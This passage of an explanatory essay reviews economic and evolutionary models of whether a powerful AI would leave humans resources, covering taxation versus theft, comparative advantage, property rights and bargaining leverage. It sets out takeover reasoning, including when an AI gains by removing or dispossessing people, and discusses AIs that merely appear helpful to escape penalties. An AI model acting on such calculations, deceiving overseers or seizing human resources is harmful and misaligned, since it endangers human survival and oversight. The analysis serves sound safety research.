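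Distance could also help by reducing the harm AI does to people. The model assumes that AI's effect on people rises with the number of AI instances per person, wherever those instances are. But if machines in space had almost no effect on Earth, Λ could be so small that people's own growth outweighed any harm. The required share would then be zero, so in the model people could survive without any help from AI.

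The results depend on several other assumptions:

- AI behaviour changes through selection. The machines in the model don't plan, so it does not answer the objection that a superintelligence would.
- Instances of one model family act independently. If they all act together, selection favours either complete alignment or none.
- In most of the population results, AI behaviour adjusts immediately to what selection favours. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, adjustment took 12 to 45 human generations.
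- The proof that dependent AI cannot eliminate people assumes that people's ability to repair it disappears as their numbers approach zero, and that AI's influence on them has an upper limit.

Nobody knows realistic values for most of the quantities involved. Assuming that AI could not repair itself, Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative and found enough alignment in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward for helpful AI in ordinary times, equal to 20% of its normal output, raised this to 36.4%. The difference suggests that rewarding AI for useful work could matter more than rescuing it after failures, though neither figure is a forecast.

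*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) offers a more hopeful model of mutualism, which tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a stable state in which people and AI gained little from each other. AI was more likely to dominate if it was more developed at the start. Removing governance also led to domination, and too much governance prevented most of the benefits as well as domination.

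These percentages describe a grid of invented starting points, so they aren't probabilities either. Chakraborty's model also assumes that each side benefits the other and that AI's growth is limited. It can show how such a partnership might remain stable, but not whether it would survive once AI could use the whole solar system and no longer needed people.

### Why a selfish AI might leave people something

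In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys if people can punish theft severely enough.

If several AIs too strong to punish rule different areas, people can move to one that takes less, so each AI has a reason to limit its demands. If one such AI rules everywhere, it has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. It gets a share of whatever people produce, so like a dictator who expects to stay in power, it would rather tax them every year than rob them once and leave them with no reason to work.

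For example, suppose theft would bring the AI 100 units of zinc this year but only 10 a year afterwards, while taxation would bring 40 every year. If the AI values each year's zinc at 90% of the previous year's, taxation is worth 400 units in total and theft is worth 190. The AI would prefer theft only if it valued next year's zinc at less than two-thirds of this year's.

Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough zinc for themselves and demand payment before producing more, since the AI could not steal zinc that had not been produced. The AI would pay if it were patient enough and otherwise ignore them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient.

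So a powerful, selfish AI would not necessarily take everything at once. But this conclusion depends on human output being worth more than anything else the AI could do with the resources people use. Suppose it could replace the miners with machines that produced 50 units a year. Theft followed by replacement would then be worth 550, compared with 400 for taxation. Making the AI more patient would no longer protect people, because it would gain more in the long term by removing them.

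The threat to produce only for subsistence has a similar weakness. Thompson assumes that an AI would gain more by ignoring poor people than by taking what little they had. That is plausible if they had only a small pile of zinc, but less plausible if they had farmland that machines could cover with solar panels.

Access to space makes people's output less valuable to an AI, because asteroids contain metals and machines can mine them. The AI would then have less reason to tax people or pay them, but also less reason to seize their metals. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI could still cause serious harm as a side effect, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. That would work only if people had something the AI wanted and could not get more easily itself.

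### Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Thompson, like many economists, points to comparative advantage as a reason people would have something to sell. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, their times fall to 25 and 45 hours. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

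The same could be true of people and AI. Even if an AI did every job better, it might spend its limited time on the jobs where its advantage was greatest and pay people to do other jobs.

Yudkowsky replies that the calculation assumes that both workforces exist. It shows that they can gain from trade, but not that people's work will pay for the land and energy they need to survive. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. European settlers likewise could have traded with Native Americans, but many valued the land more than the trade.

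The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, which receives around 360 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on that land could produce about 72 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run several dozen of today's AI chips. If land went to the highest bidder, people could keep growing food there only if each person's work were worth more to an AI than those chips would earn after covering the cost of the chips and panels. Pasture, homes and everything else people need would raise the required value further.

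The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI will be limited. Mohseni notes that Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, since it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Space would provide a great deal of energy for computing.

Cheap energy from space might also reduce the demand for farmland, which would make food cheaper. But if it let companies run far more AI, it would lower the value of human work. People who lived on wages would be safe only if their living costs fell at least as fast as their pay. People who owned land could be much better off if the AI respected their ownership.

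### Rights and bargains

Owning land protects people only if those strong enough to take it don't. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AIs a reason to support property rights. As Mohseni explains, they propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs can both expect to gain from many years of trade.

Suppose trade with people brings an AI 10 units a year, and it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Future trade is then worth 200 units, so the AI would not give it up for an attack that gained 100. If the AI needed so little from people that trade was worth only 1 unit a year, the total would fall to 20 and it would gain more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans".

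Goldstein has separately argued that people and AI are unusually likely to fail to reach a bargain. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, and a side that is growing stronger can't easily make a believable promise to keep today's terms. Suppose an AI offers people half the land now but could take all of it in ten years. People would have reason to stop its development while they still could, even if both sides would be better off with a deal the AI was certain to keep.

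Mohseni's own model gives conditions under which a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, they need leverage over it. This could come from the output the AI would lose without their cooperation, or from the damage they could do to its industry if talks fail. Together, these losses must exceed the value to the AI of the resources people need. Cheaper energy and better technology would reduce the resources people need, but once the AI needs nothing from people, their only leverage is the threat of damage.

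An AI deciding whether to attack would compare what Earth is worth to it with the damage people could do. Neither the size of the solar system nor how much the AI owned elsewhere would directly change that comparison. But moving factories into space would put more of its industry beyond people's reach, and the distance would make it harder for them to see how strong it had become.

Mohseni accepts that if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. In the discussion Mohseni describes, Matthew Barnett argues similarly that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Both points support the abundance argument for an AI with limited wants, but an AI that could always use more resources would still want Earth.

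Dependence may not protect everyone even while it lasts. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several groups, those groups compete and the price falls. A small group that controlled the only source of advanced chips would have much more power, and the rest of humanity would depend on how that group chose to treat them.

Powerful AIs could also enforce an agreement among themselves. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, an AI that leaves some for people grows slightly more slowly than one that takes everything. Mohseni shows that AIs that take everything spread unless their expected punishment, as a share of their resources, is at least as large as the share the others leave for people.

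Abundance could help a great deal here by reducing the punishment needed to enforce a rule against taking people's resources. If AIs used only Earth and left half of its resources to people, the expected punishment would have to remove at least half of an offender's resources. If they used all of the Sun's output except the sunlight that falls on Earth, which they left to people, catching one offender in a thousand and taking 1% of its resources would be more than 20,000 times the expected punishment needed. The AIs would still need a reason to enforce the rule, and a race in which small delays mattered would raise the punishment required.

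Penalties can be too harsh as well as too weak. In an example from Lo and Zhao, people penalise AIs that they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one in ten. Penalties that prevent between about 12% and 56% of an AI's copies favour honest compliance. Under weaker penalties, selfish AIs still have an advantage. Stronger ones harm misjudged honest AIs so much that AIs which only appear helpful do better. Lo and Zhao also find that the alignment produced by penalties can disappear once people can no longer impose them.

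People have the most leverage over AI now, while it still needs their factories and they can stop its development. But giving up Earth is also hardest now, while industry is confined to it. An agreement to spare the planet would therefore be easiest to keep later, when people had the least power to demand it. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms before people lose their leverage. Those terms would have to cover an industry that doesn't exist yet, and people would need some way to enforce them after AI no longer needed anything from humans.
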